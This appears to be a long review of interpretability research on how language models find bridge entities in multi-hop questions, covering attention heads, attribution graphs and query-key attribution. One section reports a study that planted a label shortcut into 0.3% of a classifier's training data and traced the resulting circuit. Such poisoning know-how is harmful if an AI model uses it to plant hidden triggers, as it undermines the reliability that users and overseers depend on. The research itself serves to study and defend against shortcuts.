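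To choose heads, the researchers had a larger model read every passage and write descriptions of the entities in it, such as "the author of *Princeps Pastorum*" for Pope John XXIII. They built 600 questions around such descriptions and gave the model under study the source passage with nine similar ones. They selected the eight heads, out of 1,152, that ranked the described entity highest on average, and called them addressing heads. All eight were in layers 18 to 22 of the model's 36. The procedure does not require people to mark gold passages.

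On 400 new questions of this kind, the addressing heads ranked the right entity first 59.0% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the best embedding method. On bridge entities from MuSiQue, the figures were 55.3% and 34.2%. The MuSiQue test put embedding methods at a disadvantage, because it used only cases where an earlier search, which relied partly on embeddings, had missed the gold passage.

The heads did worse than the embedding methods when the model processed the passages and the question separately instead of in the same prompt. Removing the heads' information about word positions made almost no difference, so they seem to match by content rather than by where a name appears.

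### Disabling the heads and changing the names

A head could point to Temple without the model using that information. Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and tested the model on 304 two-step MuSiQue questions, each with two gold passages and four distractors. They used two versions of each question, one that described the bridge entity and one that named it:

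| Heads disabled | Accuracy, bridge described | Accuracy, bridge named |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 62.5% |
| Eight addressing heads | 19.7% | 53.6% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 36.1–38.1% | 59.5–61.2% |

Disabling the heads halved accuracy when the model had to identify the bridge entity, but lowered it much less when the question named the entity. Both versions require the same second fact and have the same answer, so this comparison is stronger evidence that the heads help identify the entity than a drop on multi-hop questions alone. Disabling the heads only at the words describing the entity lowered accuracy to 27.0%, while disabling them at an equal number of other words lowered it to 37.2%. The heads therefore matter most at the description, where the model would have to identify the entity.

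The ablation doesn't show what the model does with the heads' output. The heads might write the entity's identity, which a later head uses to find the next passage, or something vaguer, such as the passage's topic. Patching in their output from a prompt with a different bridge entity would help distinguish these possibilities.

Accuracy also fell from 76.5% to 48.5% on the 400 new questions about descriptions. According to the paper, the context for these questions does not contain the gold name. The passages presumably refer to the entity in another way, since the heads would otherwise have nothing to point to.

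In a separate test similar to the swap test, the researchers took 300 questions whose passage also mentioned another entity of the same type, then replaced one of the two entities with a made-up name. In the running example, Ruth Calloway would replace either Temple or another actress. The heads ranked the made-up name first in 25% of cases when it replaced the entity that fit the description, compared with 3% when it replaced the other entity.

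The heads therefore respond to what the passage says about a name, and neither answer type nor the strangeness of the name explains the difference. But 25% is far below the 59.0% for real names, though the two sets of questions are not identical. Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that the heads select the entity that fits the description "whatever its name". That claim is too strong, because the heads seem to work much better when the name is familiar or the passage matches what the model learned in training.

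### Several bridge entities in one pass

In a question with three or four steps, each bridge entity depends on the one before. The researchers placed the gold passages for such questions among ten passages and ranked every entity that the question did not name. All the bridge entities were in the top five for 79.8% of three-step questions and 75.6% of four-step questions.

A harder test is whether the heads connect each description to the right bridge entity. They did this less often at later steps, although still well above chance:

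| Bridge entity | Ranked first at its own description | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Second step of three | 64.0% | 34.0% |
| Third step of four | 53.5% | 23.0% |

The heads beat chance by about 30 points in both rows, so the score at the third step may be lower partly because the right entity is harder to guess. But the heads still identified the wrong entity almost half the time.

Much of this information was missing at the last token of the question. When the researchers read the scores only there, the third bridge entity of a four-step question was in the top five 36.2% of the time, compared with 85.0% when they used every word. In Guo and colleagues' small transformer, by contrast, the final token looks up each step in turn. Qwen3-4B seems to do some of this lookup earlier, at the words that describe each entity.

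The experiment doesn't establish that the second lookup uses the result of the first. If the last description in a question is "the country where the composer was born", a head could connect it to the only country in the passages without identifying the composer. A test could replace the composer with one born in a different country that the passages also mention. If the lookups form a chain, the heads should then point to the new composer's country.

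### Guiding a search with attention

Liu, Tang and colleagues used the addressing heads in a search system called HyperAddress, which links passages that mention the same entity and ranks them with a random walk. The walk starts at passages and descriptions that resemble the question and moves between passages through shared entities. After the model reads the top ten passages, the heads direct more of the walk toward the entities that the question seems to describe.

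On MuSiQue, reading the passages in this way raised the share of gold passages among the top five results from 74.7% to 83.1%. The researchers also tried heads selected by LOCOS and by the query-focused score, with the same model and search system:

| Heads used to guide the search | Gold passages found, two steps | Gold passages found, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 47.8% |
| LOCOS | 86.9% | 47.8% |
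| Query-focused | 88.0% | 50.0% |
| Addressing heads | 92.3% | 57.9% |

The other heads helped somewhat on two-step questions but hardly at all on four-step ones. This supports the suspicion that scoring heads by the final answer can miss those that identify the bridge entity. But the comparison favours the addressing heads, because the researchers selected them for this task.

HyperAddress also did better than a system in which a 27-billion-parameter model wrote a reasoning step between searches. With passages from HyperAddress, the same answering model got 46.5% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, compared with 42.9% for that system. HyperAddress took about half a second to search per question and the other system took about 12 seconds, although HyperAddress first needs a large model to read and describe the whole collection.

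Attention is sometimes a poor guide to relevance. *HeadRank* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B to reorder the top 20 search results for each question. On MuSiQue, ranking the passages by attention from all heads lowered the share of gold passages in the top five from 49.5% to 46.5%. Selecting heads and training them on 211 queries raised it to 55.1%. But reordering can't recover a passage that the first search missed, and such misses are the main difficulty when the question doesn't name the passage's subject.

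### Heads for facts recalled from memory

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry a bridge entity when a model answers without passages. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B in five languages. They kept a question only if the model knew both facts and failed when part of the question was missing, which removes many questions that the model could answer from a stored link or an easy guess.

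Their design compares three questions about the same facts:

| Condition | Example | Where the bridge entity, Canada, appears |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | Of which country is Stephen Harper a citizen? | In the answer |
| Two hops | What is the capital of the country of which Harper is a citizen? | In neither the question nor the answer |
| Second hop | What is the capital of Canada? | In the question |

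A head that helps to infer Canada should matter in the first two conditions but not in the third. For each condition, the researchers estimated a head's importance $I$ from how much a small change in its strength would affect the model's error. They standardised the values and combined them:

$$\text{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{first hop}}) + z(I_{\text{two hops}}) - z(I_{\text{second hop}})$$

A head with standardised values of 2, 2.5 and 0.5 scores 4. A head that also matters when the question names Canada might have values of 2, 2.5 and 2.5 and score only 2.

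Ranking heads by the two-hop term alone gave almost the same order as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.962. Dropping only the first-hop term changed the order a lot, which suggests that the first-hop and second-hop terms usually cancel because the same heads matter in both conditions. Including these two terms reduced the number of candidate heads shared by all five languages from 305 to 191 in Llama, but the score is still less effective than its design implies at isolating heads that infer the bridge entity.

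Kim and colleagues tested the candidate heads one by one and kept those that were important in all five languages, 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen. In the four languages other than English, disabling each model's group of heads reduced the typical probability of the right answer to between 13% and 43% of its original value, while disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by at most about 5%. But this test used only two-hop questions. If disabling the heads also stopped the models from answering one-hop questions, such as what the capital of Canada is, the heads would have a more general role in recalling facts.

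Kim and colleagues also used Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues had used to read a bridge entity from a model's internal activity. For a question about the capital of Rod Laver's country, the patched model wrote about Australia, the bridge entity. But the method reads the vector for a whole layer, so it can't show which head in that layer supplied the name. Kim and colleagues applied it only to additional heads that mattered in one language, not to the shared group of 70 or 42.

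A language-specific head passed the patching check if the bridge entity appeared in at least one trial. Requiring three successful trials would have cut the number of these heads from 59 to 14 in Llama and from 184 to 71 in Qwen. The ablation is therefore much stronger evidence that these heads matter than the patching check is that they carry the bridge entity.

The researchers also doubled the output of the 70 shared heads in Llama. This corrected 37–52% of the model's errors on questions it had answered correctly in English, whereas doubling random heads corrected about 10%. Doubling the shared heads also made about a tenth of the previously correct answers wrong. As with back-patching, the gain could come from a clearer bridge entity or from a stronger preference for the final answer.

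### Heads that restore the bridge or the answer

Zhao, He and colleagues measured these two effects separately in GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 720 attention heads (*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, 2026). One of their questions asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country. The bridge entity is Portugal and the answer is Marcelo de Sousa. Replacing Santos with Lionel Messi changes both.

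They ran the model on the Messi version, restored one head's activity from the Santos version, and measured how much of the original preference returned. If $m$ is the gap in logits between the Santos answer and the Messi answer, the effect of a head is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{Messi}}}{m_{\text{Santos}} - m_{\text{Messi}}}$$

If the gap is 6 in the Santos version, −4 in the Messi version and −3.5 after restoring one head, that head recovers 0.5 of the 10-point difference, or 5%. The researchers calculated this percentage for the bridge entity and for the final answer, then averaged each over 100 cases.

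Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of either gap. Of these, 14 had more than twice as much effect on the bridge entity as on the answer, and 9 had more than twice as much effect on the answer. The other 31 contributed to both. The median layer was 23 for the heads that mainly affected the bridge entity and 31 for those that mainly affected the answer. Random labelling would produce a difference this large about 1.6% of the time.

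This order fits the account that a model takes one hop at a time, but Zhao and colleagues measured the bridge effect with a separate question that asked only for Santos's country. A bridge-dominant head may help the model give "Portugal" as an answer but not contribute when the model has to use Portugal for another step. The first-hop condition of Kim and colleagues has the same weakness. The ablation of addressing heads avoids this problem because the model had to answer the full two-step question.

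### Do the heads do more than match words?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator*, used attention heads inside an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, to find clues for the next search. They scored each head by how much attention question words gave to the bridge entity in a passage, and chose eight heads from layer 23. The system then searches for the words that receive the most attention from these heads. It found 76.5% of the gold passages on MuSiQue and 89.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 63.8% and 72.8% for an ordinary search using the same model. On HotpotQA the share hardly changed.

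They write that one of these heads "is not merely performing surface-level lexical matching". The claim rests on attention maps for two questions, in which the head concentrates on the right entity even when others of the same type are present. But the maps don't show whether the head selects that entity because it fits the description or because the words around its name also appear in the question.

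The method for choosing heads doesn't distinguish evidence finding from shortcut matching. Song and colleagues took the bridge entity from the dataset's annotations and kept an example only if that exact name appeared in the passage. Requiring the exact name doesn't mean the heads simply match words from the question, since the question normally doesn't contain that name. But a head that attended to words near those shared with the question would often score well too.

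In an ablation in the paper, removing a term for word overlap lowered the share of gold passages found on MuSiQue only from 76.4% to 74.8%. This result doesn't show how the heads choose the clue, because the term compares the extracted clue with candidate passages only after the heads have chosen it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't provide a causal explanation of how the embedding model handles multi-hop questions.

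The original prompt asked the model for evidence that would help to find the next passage. Replacing it with a prompt that asked for the final answer barely changed the share of gold passages found on MuSiQue (86.8% compared with 86.9%, using more search paths), but lowered the share on 2WikiMultihopQA from 95.8% to 92.0%. The heads may therefore respond to features of the text that have little to do with finding the next step.

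A better test would make word overlap and the description favor different people. For the Corliss Archer question, the film passage could say that the part of Corliss went to Temple, and that Calloway was a woman who had portrayed a government official in another film. More of the question's words would then appear near Calloway's name, but only Temple would fit the description. A second version would swap only the two names. Heads that match words should identify Calloway in the first version and Temple in the second, while heads that follow the description should do the reverse. Disabling the heads in both versions would show whether the next search depends on them.

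## What features show about why a model attends to a name

When an attention head attends strongly to Shirley Temple's name, its attention map looks the same whether the head is responding to the description in the question or to the words around the name. Researchers can learn more by breaking the vectors that the head compares into features and working out which features produce a high attention score. Anthropic developed this method to fill a gap in its attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

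### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached this answer through the bridge entity, Texas, or through a stored link between Dallas and Austin, which presumably appear together in many documents.

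A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to use in an explanation. The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's feed-forward layers. It uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They labelled features by looking at texts that activate them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, define four kinds of node for the graph: active features, the tokens of the prompt, possible next tokens, and error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

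$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges leading to a feature add up to its total input. To take invented numbers, a Dallas feature with activity 2 and a connection of 0.6 would contribute 1.2 to a Texas feature. If a "state" feature contributed another 0.3, the Texas feature would receive 1.5 and become active if its threshold were lower than that.

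Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The researchers' program keeps about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

The Dallas graph has two main branches. In one, features for "Dallas" and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate features for Texas. In the other, features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, they raise the probability of "Austin", partly through features that favour that word.

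Another edge runs from the Dallas features to the features that favour "Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the two steps but also uses a shortcut. Both routes contribute to the same answer, as Liu, Liu and colleagues predicted in their study of layer order.

The transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layers it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for these layers in an 18-layer test model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The error nodes correct the transcoder's errors on the prompt under study, but the resulting imitation could still reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. The Dallas study therefore also included experiments that changed features in Haiku itself.

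When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In a more specific test, the researchers replaced the bridge entity. They found features for California with a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the model must have found the capital through the features for the state.

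This is strong evidence that the second step can use the state, but it doesn't measure how much the direct path contributes to the usual answer. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and that activation may have overpowered the direct path. Replacements other than US states sometimes needed stronger activation. A better estimate would come from setting the Texas features to zero, leaving the Dallas features unchanged, and recording how much of Austin's probability remains. Even then, any information about Texas that the transcoder missed would make the direct path look stronger than it is.

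The example is also one of the successful cases that Lindsey and colleagues chose to publish. They found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same steps in a model's own neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got similar results without a transcoder. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, their program found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the output, and they picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These form six groups, which match those in the Haiku graph: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, naming a capital, and naming Austin.

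The researchers multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in line with that group's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, produced other state capitals. Changing a single neuron from the group for naming a capital could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. An answer of "Texas" resembles the "Maria" that LLaMA-2-7B gave when Yu and colleagues asked for the spouse of Mozart's mother, because in both cases the model seems to have finished the first hop but not the second.

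The agreement between two models is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues already knew which groups to expect when they picked the 23 neurons. The groups also overlap in meaning. The Dallas group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. The second could just as easily belong to the Texas group, so the line between the first entity and the bridge entity is partly the researchers' choice.

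*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares transcoder features and neurons in Gemma 2 2B on 100 prompts of the same form. Each neuron in the comparison needs two descriptions, because its activity can be positive or negative and different text may produce each sign.

### Why the graphs leave out the choice of name

Edges in these graphs add up only because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed. Otherwise, a feature could change the weights, and its effect would no longer be additive. Ameisen and colleagues record the weights from the normal run and treat them as constants, as Elhage and colleagues did to isolate the OV circuit. Arora and colleagues also freeze the weights when they calculate each neuron's influence, but they test the results in the unmodified model.

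The graphs therefore include what each head writes but not why it attends to one token instead of another. This matters little for the Dallas prompt, which names only one city. With ten passages about Corliss Archer, selecting the name is most of the task. A graph might contain a strong edge from "Temple" to the next step, but the edge would look the same whether the head attended to Temple because she played the part or because she was the only person in the text who had held office.

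In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) concede that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts. For example, when Haiku repeats the name "Sally" from earlier in a text, the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which explains what the model copied but not how it found the name.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

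Query-key attribution fills the gap by splitting the score that a head computes for two tokens. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few features from a large collection. Write the vector at the current token as $x_i = \sum_f a_f v_f + r_i$ and the vector at the token the head might read as $x_j = \sum_g b_g v_g + r_j$. Here $v_f$ and $v_g$ are the directions of the features, $a_f$ and $b_g$ are their activities, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ are everything that the features leave out. The score is then

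$$x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f b_g\; v_f^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, v_g + \text{remainder}.$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features. The remainder contains every term that involves $r_i$ or $r_j$.

Here is an invented example. A passage reads "Harlow Bridge is the work of Nora Quill. James Harlow owned the land beside it." The question asks where the designer of Harlow Bridge was born. At the end of the words "designer of Harlow Bridge", a head could read "Quill" or the surname in "James Harlow". Suppose its scores break down like this, with no remainder:

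| Feature in the question | Feature at the name | Quill | James Harlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Harlow" | The name "Harlow" | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Designer of the bridge | Person who designed the bridge | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Question about a person | Any person's name | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If the head could attend only to these two names, it would give Quill about 73% of its weight. Quill's share would fall to 8% without the pair that matches the description and rise to 97% without the pair that matches the name. This head therefore follows the description despite the competing name. The pair for "any person's name" adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

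The same-name pair contributes 0.5 to Quill's score because an earlier head could have copied a little of "Harlow" from the start of the sentence into the vector at "Quill". If that contribution were 4.0 and the description contributed nothing, Quill would still score 5.0 and get 73% of the weight. The attention map would be identical, but the head would be matching a nearby word. Song, Zhang and colleagues could not rule this out from their embedding model's attention maps.

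Researchers also need to know what the model does with the information a head reads. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading", the share of an edge between two features that each head carries. They multiply the head's attention weight by how strongly its OV circuit turns the earlier feature into the later one. Logit-Contribution Scoring is similar, but it uses the answer instead of a feature in the next layer.

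Information can pass between distant layers through a huge number of different sequences of heads, so Kamath and colleagues extract features at every layer to keep each edge short. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead simplified OLMo-7B by training it to use only 0.44% of its connections between tokens, with little loss of performance. This makes it much easier to identify the heads behind an edge, but the simplified model may not choose names in the same way as the original.

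### What Anthropic's examples show

Kamath and colleagues apply query-key attribution to several prompts given to Haiku, none of which is a multi-hop question. The examples still show that one head can attend to the same token for several reasons.

In one example, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Haiku continues with "Sally". The attention heads that read "Sally" respond to names in general, and more strongly to the names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only from the part of the computation that determines where these heads attend. Haiku then gave generic names for aunts.

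With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features work independently. A "Mary" feature matches a feature for the word after "Mary", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matches the same feature at "Sue". This resembles the competition in the Harlow example, except that both pairs favour the same word, so the prompt can't show which pair would have more influence if they favoured different words.

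Another prompt asks when the Second World War ended and lists three years. The relevant heads attend to the option that carries a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to another option changed Haiku's choice. But the researchers could not fully explain why the feature was active on 1945, because error nodes obscured its inputs. The same difficulty could arise with the Corliss Archer question. If a head attended to "Temple" because of a feature for "the person the question is about", researchers would still have to find out whether that feature came from the film passage or from a shortcut.

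In one arithmetic example, Haiku correctly answered yes when asked whether 18+5=23, but Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that it first calculated 23 and then compared the two numbers. Certain heads seemed to check directly whether the numbers fit together, using a feature for numbers that are five apart. A model may therefore answer without using an intermediate result that seems necessary to a person.

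The method explains one score at a time, while an attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens a head could read. Researchers can compare the tokens by hand, as in the Harlow table, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter. They also had to intervene on about 3–10% of all heads to change the model's answer in the Aunt Sally example, possibly because other heads compensate when some stop attending to the name.

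### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a shortcut they had planted themselves. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted one actor's name if the review was positive and another's if it was negative. The model only chooses between two labels, so the task involves no bridge entity and no search for an answer.

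Those few reviews had a large effect on the model's accuracy:

| Review | Original name | Name from positive reviews | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Eshuijs and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find the components responsible. The first feed-forward layer processes the actor's name, and a few heads in late layers then attend to it and add information that favours one label. The researchers inserted this circuit's activity from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11 points, compared with 19.5 points when the review contained the "negative" actor. The circuit therefore accounts for a little more than half of the effect.

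Disabling the heads cut the average harm of a misleading name from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point, so these heads matter mainly for the shortcut.

The researchers describe the model as deciding before it has processed the whole review, which is true in a limited sense. The vector at the actor's name already contains information that favours a label, and it cannot reflect later words. But the heads act at the end of the prompt, when the model has access to every word.

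A stored link in question answering could work the same way, with a late head attending to "Corliss Archer" and directly promoting "Chief of Protocol". The experiment doesn't establish this, because GPT-2 had only two labels and learned the link from a planted pattern. Links that a much larger model learns from ordinary text may be spread over many more components.

Eshuijs and colleagues also used their findings to score how much each word pushes these heads toward a label. They caution that a token can hold information about everything before it, so a high score for a full stop might reflect the whole sentence. Similarly, a high score for "Temple" in a HotpotQA passage could reflect earlier details about her.

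### Heads outside the task that identified them

Researchers usually name an attention head after its behaviour on one kind of prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking what a head does across ordinary text and applies it to heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One head already known for measuring the width of a line of text also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The feature pairs suggested that it covers every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

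The head that selects multiple-choice answers has a more general function. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for example when the model classifies the sentiment of a text or follows a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think these are probably all a single behaviour but are not fully convinced.

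A third head attends to names that don't fit. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. A researcher studying entities who saw strong attention between a country and a city might wrongly assume that the head had found the country the city is in.

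The same head once attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head responded to this copied information, which was not visible in the text at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

In this example, the score Liu, Tang and colleagues use for addressing heads would miss any information about Temple that an earlier head had moved to another word, because it counts only what a head reads from mentions of an entity. They also chose their heads using questions that describe an entity, and the heads may well do other things on other text.

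### Bindings that sparse autoencoders miss

Query-key attribution works best when the autoencoder has a feature for whatever the head responds to. In the Harlow example, the head responds to "person who designed the bridge", which combines an entity with a relation. Researchers call this a binding.

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* examines bindings in a two-layer, attention-only transformer that retrieves facts such as where Alice and Bob live. The first layer gives each fact an "address" made from its entity and relation, and stores the answer separately. The second layer finds the fact whose address matches the question.

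A probe could read the complete address with 100% accuracy. The sum of an entity vector and a relation vector explained 99.8% of the variation in the addresses. When the researchers patched the address, the model gave the answer from a distractor, which shows that it used this information. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity did not produce clean features for the complete addresses, but their reconstructions preserved the information, since the model still solved the task perfectly with them.

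An address of this kind would make evidence finding look like word matching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a head adds 3 to a fact's score if the entity matches and 3 if the relation matches. The question asks who played Corliss Archer. A fact about who played her scores 6, while a fact about who created her and a fact about who played someone else score 3 each. The correct fact gets about 91% of the weight. However, the list of feature pairs would contain only a match on "Corliss Archer" and a match on "played", which could pass for word matching. A researcher would have to compare the scores of all three facts to see that the head gives the most weight to the one fact in which both matches occur.

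The result comes from a very small model. Larger models form features for at least some combinations, such as Haiku's feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, but it is unclear how often they have one for a combination as specific as the actress who played Corliss Archer.

### Methods that need no trained features

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split attention scores without training an autoencoder. They choose a property and collect the keys of tokens that have it ($k^+$) and of tokens that lack it ($k^-$). With $q$ for the query, they calculate

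$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^+)^{T}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q\,(k^-)^{T}\right].$$

If the two sets of tokens are otherwise the same on average, the difference isolates the part of the comparison that depends on the property. The main directions of this difference show where the head represents the property in its queries and keys.

They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes and ask, for example, which box holds the jam. If the jam came second in the list, a head could find its box by matching either the word "jam" or the second position. Changing either the name or the position information in the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. The heads therefore combined the object's name with its position in the list, although only the name is reliable if the order changes.

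Part of each attention score remained unexplained. Researchers also have to choose which properties to test, so the method can't reveal a shortcut nobody thought of. It would work for the choice between Quill and Harlow because the two competing explanations are already known. A researcher could vary the matching words while keeping the description the same, then do the reverse, and measure how much of the score depends on each.

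Neurons are another option that requires no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. In its tests, neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results make neurons more credible as units for a graph like the Dallas one. But neurons belong to the feed-forward layers, so they alone do not explain why an attention head attends to a name.

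Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking it into components like these. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. This was partly because the team increasingly needs interpretability to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

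Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, readers will see fewer of the intermediate steps in their answers, including any bridge entity the models used.
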